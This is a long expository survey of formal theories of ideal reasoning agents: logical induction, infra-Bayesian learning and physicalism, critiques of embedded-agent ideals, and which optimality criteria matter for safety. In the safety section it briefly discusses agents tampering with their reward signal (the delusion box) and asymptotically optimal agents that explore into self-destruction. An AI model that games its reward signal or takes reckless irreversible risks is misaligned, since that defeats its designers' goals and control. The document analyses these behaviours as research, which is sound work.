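Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute a logical inductor. Their algorithm lists all efficient traders and combines them into one firm, limiting each trader's budget and giving less weight to those later in the list. Each day, it searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

Such prices exist because traders must respond to prices continuously. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. The definition excludes this trader because its orders jump from buying to selling. If its orders changed gradually, it would neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

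A logical inductor's prices converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. The inductor also learns to predict its current prices and to treat its future prices as more accurate than its current ones. These properties all follow from requiring that no efficient trader exploits the market, which is good evidence that the requirement captures something important about reasoning.

But the guarantees constrain prices very little on any particular day. A market that posts absurd prices for a million days and then copies a logical inductor is itself a logical inductor. No program can calculate, for every statement and margin, a day after which the statement's price will stay within that margin of $1 if the statement is provable. The price of an unprovable statement eventually stays some distance below $1, so such a program would let us determine whether any statement was provable,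 which is impossible in general. We would search for a proof while checking whether the price fell outside smaller and smaller margins after the calculated days.

The algorithm also doesn't choose actions or prioritize calculations. A robot that needs to know within a second whether its brakes will stop it can't direct the algorithm's computation to that question. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

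### Hypotheses as sets of probabilities

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to address the problem of learning without a grain of truth, and began publishing it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The agent's uncertainty among these distributions is Knightian, meaning that it assigns them no probabilities. The agent chooses the policy whose worst-case expected reward over the set is highest.

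*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process, which may be working against the agent, sets both probabilities before each play. The first machine guarantees an average of only 0.3 and the second guarantees 0.4, so the agent always plays the second.

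A Bayesian agent needs a prior as well as these limits. If it is sure that the machines pay 0.7 and 0.4, it plays the first and may end up with an average of 0.3. If it considers all the permitted probabilities equally likely, it expects 0.5 from the first machine and 0.6 from the second, so it plays the second, as the infra-Bayesian agent does. The example is therefore a weak argument against Bayesian agents in general, but it shows that their choice can depend on a prior that the known facts don't supply.

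Worst-case reasoning can also make an agent abandon a good plan halfway through. Suppose a hypothesis contains two distributions. A light turns green with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second; otherwise it turns red and the agent receives a reward of 1. If the light is green, the agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or a gamble that pays 1 under the first distribution and 0 under the second.

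| Plan for a green light | First distribution | Second distribution | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe reward | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Gamble | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Before the light changes, gambling is the better plan. If the light turns green and the agent only applies Bayes' rule to each distribution, the gamble is worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent switches to the safe reward, which is worth 0.5.

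The infra-Bayesian update prevents this. For each distribution, the agent keeps the probability that distribution gave to a green light and the expected reward from the red branch. Under the second distribution, for example, it still counts the 0.9 it would have expected from red. The two plans keep the values in the table, and the agent gambles as planned. The disadvantage is that the agent counts rewards from a branch it knows did not happen. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which tells an agent to follow the policy that looked best before it made any observations, has the same feature.

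### Regret against a guaranteed value

Regret usually compares an agent with the best policy for the true environment. By that standard, the infra-Bayesian agent can do badly at the slot machines. If the first machine always pays 0.7 and the second always pays 0.4, the agent keeps playing the second and loses 0.3 per play forever. With other payoffs, an agent that always plays the first machine could lose even more, up to 0.5 per play, and neither agent's average loss is guaranteed to shrink.

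Appel and Kosoy instead compare the agent with what a hypothesis guarantees. For a hypothesis $M$, let $M(a)$ be the set of outcome distributions it allows after action $a$, and let $f^M(a)$ be the lowest expected reward in that set. The regret of an agent $\pi$ over $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, M, T) = \max_{\theta \,\models\, M}\left(T \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbf{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right).$$

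The outer maximum covers every environment $\theta$ that stays within the limits set by $M$, including environments that change over time or react to the agent's past actions. The first term in the brackets is the total reward that the best action guarantees. For the two machines, this total is $0.4T$, so an agent that always plays the second machine has no positive regret, however much the first one pays.

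The agent learns by considering several hypotheses. Suppose it has a second hypothesis, under which the first machine always pays with probability at least 0.6 and the other machine's behavior is left unspecified. If both hypotheses are true, an agent with low regret against each must eventually average about 0.6 or more, whereas an average of 0.4 is enough if only the original is true. Both hypotheses can be true at once, unlike complete descriptions that disagree, and the agent benefits from whichever true one guarantees more.

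Appel and Kosoy's definition sets a more modest goal than matching the best action in hindsight, which lets it avoid an earlier impossibility result. That result shows that, for some tasks with several steps per episode, regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

### How the agent learns, and how fast

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm forecasts the outcome of each action and chooses actions that have a high forecast reward or help to distinguish between hypotheses. The forecasts come from another market, in which each hypothesis has a bettor that bets against any forecast the hypothesis rules out. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The forecasts therefore can't keep violating a true hypothesis, because its bettor would keep winning until it had more than the total wealth in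 the market.

The resulting bound on total error is small. Appel and Kosoy measure the error in each round by the squared Hellinger distance from the forecast to the nearest distribution the hypothesis allows, which lies between 0 and 1. With 1,000 hypotheses, there is at least a 99 per cent probability that the errors relative to a true hypothesis add up to at most about 12.2 over the whole run.

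Forecasts can be accurate in this sense and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a machine pays 0.8 on average, and the market includes the true hypothesis that it pays at least 0.7 on average. A constant forecast of 0.9 is consistent with that hypothesis, but it could lead the agent to choose this machine over a better one. The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor, which profits when forecasts overestimate the reward. This bettor limits the total overestimate to an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

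Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to tasks divided into episodes, such as repeated attempts to clean a room. With $S$ possible states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $T$ episodes, the regret is at most of the order of

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, when rewards meet a condition that roughly limits the total per episode to 1. The previous best bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound on total regret is 10 times as high, while the old one is about 22 times as high. In both cases the average regret per episode goes to zero.

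On the same reward scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower than the old one only after about $S^7 A$ episodes, which is 50 million for 10 states and 5 actions. The same paper also gives a bound proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ for robust linear bandits, a class of one-step tasks whose hypotheses correspond to points in a space of $Z$ dimensions. This bound grows in proportion to $Z$, whereas an earlier bound by Kosoy grew with $Z^2$.

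Two limitations matter for a physical agent. First, the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether a fast algorithm can achieve a similar bound for the episodic tasks. Second, the theory assumes that each episode starts afresh, with the same hypothesis still applying, so a mistake in one episode can't remove options in the next, whereas a robot could break in its first episode and be unable to attempt another.

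### A small working agent

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for one-step problems with a few possible outcomes. They tested it on two machines that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the machine that pays more often also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which machine pays more often, but assigns no probability to the world being risky.

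| Worlds and agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% risky, infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky, Bayesian with the correct prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky, Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky, infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky, Bayesian with the correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In the mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The better machine earns 0.4 more per play in those worlds, so this regret equals that of choosing the worse machine 99 times.

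The agent also solved a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. It evaluates whole policies, including the predictor's response to each, and takes only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55 per cent. This is the best policy, but Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs, so it had nothing to learn. They also acknowledge that their agent's regret bounds grow in proportion to time. The experiments therefore illustrate the worst-case rule but do not demonstrate the faster learning that Appel and Kosoy proved possible.

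### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

The agents discussed so far treat their own actions and observations as special. A hypothesis about what a robot will see must describe the physical world and specify which camera in it supplies the robot's observations. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, avoid this special treatment. Their hypotheses concern physical states and the results of computations, and different hypotheses can describe physical states in different terms. An operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running. The agent can locate itself by finding where the universe runs its own program.

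This step requires Knightian uncertainty. A pocket calculator multiplying two large numbers seems to be running the multiplication because its display would be different if the product were different. But the product is a mathematical fact, so it could not have been different. If a hypothesis already includes every such fact, this test becomes trivial, and almost every program counts as running everywhere. A hypothesis that leaves the product open can represent the link between the product and the display.

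One consequence of the original theory, known as the monotonicity principle, is that its agents can't regard an additional computation as making the world worse. If minds are computations, such an agent can value a world because it contains a happy person, but can't object to a world because it also contains someone in pain. Kosoy, in a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, called the principle's apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every known solution required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) offers new definitions without the monotonicity requirement.

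That change removes a serious restriction on the agent's goals, but it doesn't make the theory practical. Kosoy's review reported that most of the preceding year had gone into regret bounds for simpler agents, with little progress on the open problems of physicalism. Traps also remain a problem. A physicalist agent can't in general be sure of learning which physical hypothesis is true, because the experiment needed to find out might destroy the agent.

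### Learning the predictable part of a sequence

Incomplete hypotheses can also help an agent that makes ordinary probability forecasts. As Kusum showed for the copying environment, a Solomonoff-style predictor with a reflective oracle can learn one part of a sequence when the rest is arbitrary. The general theorem also covers rules that only limit a probability to a range.

Suppose a sequence consists of pairs of bits. An adversary chooses the first bit of each pair in any way it likes. The second bit is 1 with a probability that always lies between 0.6 and 0.8 but may vary within that range. Kusum's proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis built from the predictor's own forecasts:

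1. For the first bit of each pair, the hypothesis copies the predictor's forecast.
2. For the second bit, it also copies the forecast if that lies between 0.6 and 0.8.
3. If the forecast is outside the range, the hypothesis moves it to the nearest limit. A forecast of 0.5 becomes 0.6.

As in the copying environment, neither forecaster has an advantage on the adversary's bits. On the second bits, the hypothesis has an advantage whenever the predictor's probability is outside the range. If the predictor assigns probability 0.5 and the true probability is 0.6, the hypothesis loses about 0.029 bits less on average. Because of the oracle, this hypothesis is one of the predictor's own. If its weight is $2^{-100}$, its total advantage cannot exceed 100 bits, so the predictor can make an error of this size only about 3,400 times on average.

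In general, let $d_t$ be the distance from the forecast at step $t$ to the range that the rule allows. If $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for calculating the ranges, then

$$2\,\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\right] \le (K + C)\ln 2,$$

where the constant $C$ doesn't depend on the rule. For $K + C = 100$, the forecast is more than 0.1 outside the range at most about 3,500 times on average, and more than 0.01 outside it at most about 350,000 times. The bound holds however the adversary chooses the other bits, even if no program could generate them.

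Kosoy had previously constructed a forecaster that learns from a wider variety of incomplete models. Kusum shows that the universal predictor with a reflective oracle learns rules of this kind without special construction, and bounds its errors. The result covers only forecasts, not how an agent should act when a rule allows a wide range of outcomes.

Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. If there are infinitely many steps where it assigns a probability near 0.7 to a 1, then in the long run about 70 per cent of those steps are 1s. Logical inductors have a weaker guarantee, because they may have to assign probabilities to many statements before they learn whether any of them is true.

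Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more statements, where one unpredictable digit decides whether all the statements in a group are true. 50 cents is a sensible price for each statement, but if the group of 1,000 is true, at least 90 per cent of the statements so far are true. If the next group of 10,000 is then false, the share falls to 10 per cent or less. Kusum's predictor sees each bit before it forecasts the next, so it can recognise the pattern as soon as a new group begins.

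### Comparing the guarantees

The three main results apply to different tasks, so a stronger guarantee in one row of the table doesn't make that method a replacement for the others.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | No efficient trader can make unlimited profit at limited risk | A process that gradually publishes theorems | Computable, with no computable limit on how long learning takes |
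| Appel and Kosoy's algorithm | Average reward approaches at least what any true hypothesis guarantees | A true hypothesis on its list, though it can be incomplete, and rounds that start afresh | Explicit regret bounds, but no efficient algorithm |
| Kusum's predictor | Forecasts approach the range allowed by any true rule of the right kind | A computable rule and a reflective oracle | At best limit computable, with a bound on errors but not on running time |

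Only Appel and Kosoy's result is about choosing actions, and its usefulness depends on the hypotheses. If the robot's only true hypothesis puts no limits on what people might do, its guaranteed reward may be zero, and an agent that earns nothing meets the standard. Allowing incomplete hypotheses makes it much easier for one to be true, but the designer still has to find hypotheses that rule out enough to guarantee a useful reward.

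Wyeth divides research on computational uncertainty into approaches where the agent assigns probabilities to the results of unfinished computations, such as UDT, and approaches where it doesn't, such as infra-Bayesianism. Logical induction also uses such probabilities. Wyeth expects a proper version of UDT to be hard to find because it would involve much of computational complexity theory. He notes that the best current proposals are claimed to outperform every polynomial-time method but take exponential time themselves.

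He considers infra-Bayesianism more promising because it aims to produce algorithms with provably good properties. But he cautions that a superintelligent system might have discovered better algorithms than the researchers trying to model it. A guarantee for their algorithm would then be of little help in predicting how that system behaves. This matters less to engineers who analyse only the system they build, but they would need a theory detailed enough to build it from, and the present algorithms are too slow for that.

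## Whether embedded agents have an ideal at all

The guarantees in the previous section are less demanding than AIXI's definition, but they still assume that some general standard applies to a physical agent. Several critics doubt this. Their arguments weaken the claims that an agent could use its ideal to guide its thinking and that one ideal could apply to every machine. They don't count against the narrower claim that some program does best on a given machine in given environments.

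### A rule for someone outside the universe

The first argument began in 2018 as a comment by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist on *Embedded World-Models*, the instalment of *Embedded Agency* about agents smaller than their worlds. In *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, nostalgebraist observes that most theories of ideal reasoning have two parts. One is a class $S$ of strategies that agents could run in practice. The other is a rule $R$ that either searches all of $S$ for the strategy that looks best given the observations so far, or averages the strategies, weighted by their past performance. $R$ can compete with the best member of $S$ almost by definition, because it can draw on every strategy in $S$.

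But $R$ usually isn't a member of $S$. Solomonoff's prior averages over computable predictors but is itself uncomputable. The logical induction algorithm takes more than polynomial time to combine traders that run in polynomial time.

Suppose a robot has one second to make each forecast, and 1,000 forecasting programs that each take a full second to run. Averaging them all might give better forecasts, but it would take about 17 minutes. A robot 1,000 times as fast could compute that average in time. But it could also run much more demanding programs that each take it a full second, and it wouldn't have time to average those.

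Any averaging that a robot can carry out is therefore already part of some strategy in $S$, and the ideal describes only the extra benefit of averaging that no robot can carry out. For the same reason, nostalgebraist thinks it is misleading to say that good programs approximate the ideal. A strong chess player will often make the same moves as someone who consults every possible player and weights their advice by past results, but does so without consulting anyone.

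One reader replied with a different chess example. Perfect play requires searching every line to the end of the game, which is infeasible. But a program that searches a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning plays quite well, and it seems natural to call this an approximation of the full search. nostalgebraist answered that many different procedures can have the same optimum as their limit, and that some of them work badly when cut short. For example, the first five terms of the series $4 - 4/3 + 4/5 - \dots$ for π add up to 3.34, while John Machin's formula of 1706, with five terms of its main series, gives π correctly to seven decimal places. Both truncate procedures that converge to π, so truncation alone can't explain why one is so much more accurate.

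This is right about explanation, but we still need the value of π to know that 3.34 is a poor estimate. An ideal can also help an engineer find faults. Another reader gave the example of software that works out how a depth camera is moving. The general problem is very hard, but it becomes manageable if the engineer assumes that successive images differ mainly by simple shifts, rotations and stretches. When the software fails, the engineer can check that assumption first. Veness and colleagues diagnosed their Monte Carlo version of AIXI similarly, tracing its weak exploration to a lack of computation for long-range planning.

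### Reflective AIXI and real robots

The claim that $R$ lies outside $S$ has at least one important exception. Reflective AIXI belongs to the class it optimises over, because it is a machine with a reflective oracle. A reader raised this just after nostalgebraist had suggested that the series of ever more powerful rules might stop at some fixed point, and nostalgebraist accepted that the work on reflective oracles was very relevant.

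The reply that followed distinguishes between a theory of embedded agents that applies to agents as powerful as the theory's own ideal and one that applies to agents of arbitrarily low power. Reflective AIXI provides the first, which explains why reflective AIXI itself is well designed, but not why a real robot is well or badly designed. *Embedded World-Models* seems to call for the second, because it describes embedded agents as having limited resources and learning in ways that ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't capture.

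Reflective AIXI therefore defeats the general form of the objection, but nostalgebraist is right about the robot. Bounded optimality handles that case better. The boundedly optimal program is in $S$ by definition, because the machine can run it. Finding that program may take more computing power than the machine has, but a designer can do the search in advance. A reader similarly pointed out that a computer can spend all night planning the routes that mail truck drivers follow in the morning.

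Bounded optimality can also explain why a design is bad. The thorough postcode reader fails because it needs 10 seconds per letter and has 4. The objection only rules out using the definition as an instruction to the agent, which can't search through all its possible programs while the letters arrive. Orseau and Ring's ranking of starting configurations is likewise a standard for programmers.

### Could an ideal agent believe in its own origin?

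A 2025 forum discussion includes an argument that an embedded agent defined, like AIXI, as the maximum of a simple scoring function would be wrong about itself. An embedded agent should be able to reason accurately about where it came from. If it is literally the highest-scoring agent, then on this argument some process must have listed every possible agent, scored each one and picked the winner, which no physical process has the resources to do. A sensible agent would conclude that a messy process had produced it and that it probably wasn't the maximum of anything. The ideal agent would reach the same conclusion, which in its case would be false.

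The argument's author takes this as a reason to define only what counts as a good enough agent, and to study the physical processes that could produce such agents. John Wentworth had earlier pursued this idea under the name "selection theorems".

Some environments are rich enough to run the whole search, as a reader objected. There are about a million programs of 20 bits, and an ordinary computer could test every one in a simple simulated game. If it installed the winner in a robot, the robot would be right to believe that an exhaustive search had selected it. But this doesn't help with an AGI in our world, because even a computer with the mass of the Earth couldn't exhaustively search programs much longer than 300 bits.

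A more general reply is that finding a maximum doesn't always require checking every candidate. Russell and Subramanian's method, for example, finds the best program for their mail sorter without trying every program. An agent that knew this method could reasonably believe that its designers had found the optimum.

Even when no such shortcut exists, the argument shows only that an ideal agent should doubt that it is ideal. In a lottery with a million tickets and one prize, every ticket holder has good reason to expect to lose, even though one of them will win. The objection would rule out an ideal only if the definition required the agent to know that it was ideal, and neither bounded optimality nor Orseau and Ring's definition requires this.

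Another participant proposed separating the ideal agent from its physical instance, just as abstract arithmetic is separate from the pocket calculator that carries it out with imperfect parts. On this view, the ideal is a mathematical object, and the physical machine reasons about how to approximate it. This avoids the false belief, but the designer still faces the earlier question of which approximations are good.

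### Unlimited computation by different routes

An example with a lock shows how Wyeth's "theory of nothing" could arise. In this example, the result of unlimited computation depends on whether the agent or its world grows faster. The agent can either take a safe reward of 0.1 or try to open a lock with a prize of 1 behind it. It has time to try $2^b$ different keys.

- If the key has $b/2$ bits, the agent can try every key and always wins the prize.
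- If the key has $2b$ bits, its chance of opening the lock is $2^{-b}$, which is about one in a million for $b = 20$ and one in a trillion for $b = 40$.

As $b$ grows without limit, the agent's computation becomes unlimited in both cases, but the best choice is the lock in the first case and the safe reward in the second. What an agent with unlimited computation should do therefore depends on how hard the world's problems become as $b$ grows. AIXI roughly represents a limit in which the agent becomes more computationally powerful than every world it considers, and reflective AIXI roughly represents one in which the agent and its world are equally powerful.

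This would defeat the idea of a single unlimited ideal but leave some results intact. Wyeth points out that a few problems of embedding seem to have little to do with computation, such as when the environment corrupts the agent's code, or when the agent reasons in certain ways from its own existence or actions. The cleaning robot should keep out of the radioactive room however fast its processor is. A theory of unlimited agents can still be informative about cases like this, where the right choice is the same along every route to unlimited computation.

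Wyeth also thinks critics of AIXI demand a great deal when they ask for a complete theory of embedded agency. Such a theory would have to cover efficient agents, so a full solution would be something like the best program for a particular machine, or better still for machines of every size. That would amount to a design for superintelligence and would solve everything except alignment (giving the system the right aims), which he says one would hope to get as a corollary.

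If he is right, the lack of a complete theory is only weak evidence that physical agents have no ideal, because we shouldn't expect the theory to be easy to find. Defining an ideal agent is also much easier than designing one. For example, Russell and Subramanian could define the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer without being able to write it.

### Is there a clean theory of limited agents?

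A best program can exist even if nobody can describe it neatly. *We are confused about agency* (Wyeth, 2026) argues that maximising expected utility works quite well as a theory of ideal agents, but Wyeth doesn't expect a very clean theory of agents with limited computation. He compares agency to life. Biology has unifying principles, such as evolution, and physical limits that apply to every organism, but organisms use many different mechanisms. Limited agents may likewise need different theories for different aspects of their behaviour.

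One commenter replied that the faults in expected utility theory suggest that a better theory exists, as anomalies in physics did before Einstein. Another added that a theory of agents with a computational limit $b$ should approach the theory of unlimited agents as $b$ grows, and is probably wrong if it doesn't. Wyeth answered that this is a condition a clean theory would have to meet if one existed, but not a reason to think one does. The lock example makes the requirement harder to use, because it has two limits and a correct theory would have to reproduce both.

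The analogy with biology can also support his critics. A biologist in 1900 knew about evolution but not about the networks of genes that regulate one another, and couldn't have said which concept was missing. The same commenter gave the example of a laptop's operating system, which has to be complicated to work with many kinds of hardware but is still far easier to understand than an unstructured mass of machine code. So even if no short theory covers every limited agent, we could understand them much better than we do now. Wyeth is only about 65 per cent confident that "confused" is the wrong word for the present state of knowledge.

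Commenters also raised the more basic question of whether agents exist as separate things at all. One argued that the boundary between an agent and its surroundings is part of our description of the world, not part of the world itself. Another replied that a chair and the floor are objectively separate because the bonds within each are much stronger than the bonds between them. Similarly, far more information flows within each commenter's brain than between the two of them.

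The reply is convincing for chairs and people but less so for software spread across many machines. Wyeth treats agents as a cluster of similar things with no sharp definition. He counts a dog and Amazon as agents, doubts that a thermostat is one, and says evolution is not. An optimality criterion can work despite this vagueness if it ranks definite objects, such as programs for a particular computer.

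### Computational dualism

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, challenges the practice of ranking programs. Let $f_1$ be a program, $f_2$ the hardware that interprets it and $f_3$ the environment in which it succeeds or fails. The outcome is $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, so the same program can produce different results on different hardware or in a different environment. A claim that $f_1$ is the best program is therefore subjective if it ignores $f_2$ and $f_3$. Bennett calls the belief in intelligent software "computational dualism", after René Descartes, who thought that an immaterial mind acted on the body through the pineal gland. Bennett argues that in AI, software has taken the place of the mind and a Turing machine has taken the place of the gland.

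His main evidence is Leike and Hutter's result that AIXI's optimality depends on the reference machine. This fits his argument less closely than it appears to, because the reference machine sets the weights of AIXI's hypotheses and need not be the hardware that runs the agent. Both kinds of dependence undermine claims of optimality that don't specify the machine, but changing the reference machine alters what the agent expects, while changing the hardware alters what a given program does.

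*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) takes the opposite view, that computers are Turing machines and their physical form doesn't influence their computations. This view is sound if only the final output matters, since a slow computer and a fast one can compute the same product of two numbers. But the paper assumes that computation and energy are so abundant that the amount inference uses can be ignored, whereas for a physical agent, the time a computation takes and the heat it produces are part of the result.

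Bennett's argument succeeds against any ideal for software considered apart from a machine. It doesn't apply to bounded optimality, whose formula $V(l, M, E)$ includes the program, the machine and the environment. The claim that reader A is the best of the four postcode programs on the original machine depends on the machine but is still objective. Orseau and Ring's definition already lets the world do the agent's computing, which is close to what Bennett recommends.

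*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) develops Bennett's alternative, which starts from the environment instead of the agent and assumes little more than that the environment has at least one state. In this approach, a fact is a set of states in which something is true. A body has a vocabulary of facts, and a statement is any combination of those facts that can all be true together. The weakness of a statement is the number of statements that contain it, including itself. If the vocabulary consists of three independent facts, "the light is on", "the door is shut" and "the window is open", the statement that the light is on has a weakness of 4. Adding that the door is shut reduces the weakness to 2.

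To learn a task from examples, the agent chooses the weakest policy that gives exactly the correct outputs for them, so it commits to no more than the examples require. Bennett proves that this policy is the most likely to work on a larger task if all tasks are equally likely. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) reports that, in tests on binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest policy improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent over choosing the simplest.

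This approach also addresses an objection from a reader of *Embedded World-Models*, who cited the Conant–Ashby theorem that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" and doubted that an agent with an incomplete model could act optimally. Bennett argues that an agent needs to model only the aspects of the world that its goals depend on. A thermostat can keep a room warm by registering whether it is too cold, without a model of the furniture.

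The theory still depends on an arbitrary choice of vocabulary. Suppose the room's vocabulary gains one more fact, "the door is shut and the light is off". The weakness of "the door is shut" rises from 4 to 6, while that of "the light is on" stays at 4, even though nothing in the room has changed. Bennett's upper bound on intelligence avoids the problem by choosing the best vocabulary as well as the best policy, and the vocabulary of all possible facts always qualifies as best. But he concedes that no real system can reach this bound, because anything we build has a finite vocabulary, and one that is too large can make tasks intractable.

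The assumption that all tasks are equally likely is also a choice of weights. Bennett defends it by arguing that any other choice would imply that the environment prefers some goals to others. But an environment without preferences can still present some tasks far more often than others. A household robot, for example, will sweep floors more often than it follows arbitrary rules about lights and doors. Bennett also offers a comparison that needs no weights, in which one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and some others. This leaves most pairs of systems unranked, such as a robot that can only sweep and one that can only sort mail.

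## Which optimality criteria matter for safety

Criteria that leave many agents unranked can still rank the options in a single choice very differently. Suppose a machine can press a button that gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever, or pull a lever it has never tried. The lever either gives 0.9 per step forever or puts the machine in a trap where the reward is 0 forever. The machine cannot tell which from anything it observes beforehand.

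If the trap has probability $p$, pulling the lever has an expected reward of $0.9(1-p)$ per step. A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward as AIXI does, therefore pulls it when $p$ is below 4/9. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually pulls it whatever $p$ is, because if the lever were good and it never pulled, it would stay 0.4 below the best value forever. The good and bad worlds look identical until the pull, so this agent is also certain to pull the lever when it is a trap. A worst-case agent that considers both worlds possible never pulls, because the worst outcome is 0 if it pulls and 0.5 if it doesn't.

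The table gives each agent's expected reward per step in the long run.

| Agent | Trap has probability 0.1 | Trap has probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Pulls at once: 0.81 | Never pulls: 0.5 |
| Asymptotically optimal | Pulls eventually: 0.81 | Pulls eventually: 0.009 |
| Worst-case | Never pulls: 0.5 | Never pulls: 0.5 |

The Bayes-optimal agent does best in both columns, but only because the table assumes its probabilities are right. If it puts the chance of a trap at 0.1 when 99 in 100 such levers are traps, it expects 0.81 but gets 0.009 on average.

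The calculations above also use only recorded rewards, so they would stay the same if the lever yielded 0.9 by tampering with the reward signal, as the delusion box does. A criterion is therefore useful for safety only if it constrains the agent within some known time, since a guarantee about the distant future allows any disaster before then. It should also limit the harm an agent does when its designers give it the wrong goal. Most of the criteria fail at least one of these tests.

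### Destroyed or incapacitated

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved a general version of the lever result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a computable policy would have at least a fixed probability of causing the event within a fixed number of steps.

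If the event is the agent's destruction, then either it happens or the agent eventually stops getting any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and his co-authors call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability to become incapable of destroying itself. They point out that mental hospitals treat even a pen as giving someone that capacity. The term wouldn't fit a chess program, even though it can't destroy itself either.

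The theorem needs one assumption, called No Heaven, which is that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. The lever world satisfies it, because nothing there pays more than 0.9. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some computable policy only $n$ times in a situation that keeps recurring.
2. Some computable environment matches the true one until trial $n+1$ and pays the maximum reward forever after it. The agent never sees any evidence against this environment.
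3. In that environment the agent would keep falling short of the best value by a fixed margin, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore try every computable policy infinitely often in every recurring situation.
4. One of those policies destroys it with probability at least $\varepsilon$ per trial, so its chance of surviving $n$ trials is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is 37 per cent after 1,000 trials and about 0.005 per cent after 10,000.

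The same happens to a weakly asymptotically optimal agent if the dangerous situation takes up a lasting fraction of its time. It also happens to Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, even without the No Heaven assumption. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

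AIXI can escape because it sometimes stops exploring, which looked like a defect by the standard of asymptotic optimality. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can take a certain reward of 0.5 or try an action that gives a reward of 1 from some unknown time onward, or never. Trying it on the first step is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, any further attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so it should stop for good.

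The theorem doesn't limit how long an agent might survive before it is destroyed. Inq explores less and less often, and could easily survive beyond the useful life of a robot. Some sensible precautions also count as incapacitation under the theorem, since an engineer who fences off every cliff makes the fall inaccessible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare such precautions to those of parents, who arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can break an arm but not a neck. The theorem therefore poorly predicts what will happen to any particular machine, but it is a strong reason not to make asymptotic optimality a design goal. In a dangerous world, an agent can meet that goal only by taking every kind of risk still open to it.

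### Pessimism with a mentor

An agent can leave its exploration to someone who knows the dangers. The same paper describes Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its actions when it expects to learn a lot from watching, and otherwise maximises expected reward. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested it on a 10 by 10 grid, where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7 per cent of steps and got more reward than the mentor, BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling. Its exploration is safe, but it can still generalise badly and walk into a trap while pursuing reward.

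*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) closes that gap by making the agent's own choices cautious too. The agent ranks its hypotheses about the world by probability and keeps the top ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the hypotheses it kept. This resembles the infra-Bayesian rule, except that an ordinary Bayesian calculation determines the set of hypotheses.

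If the lever is a trap with probability 0.1, an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ has to keep both hypotheses, because the hypothesis that the lever is not a trap has a weight of only 0.9, so it presses the button. With $\beta = 0.8$, the agent keeps only that hypothesis and pulls the lever. By setting $\beta$, the designer chooses how unlikely a disaster must be before the agent ignores it.

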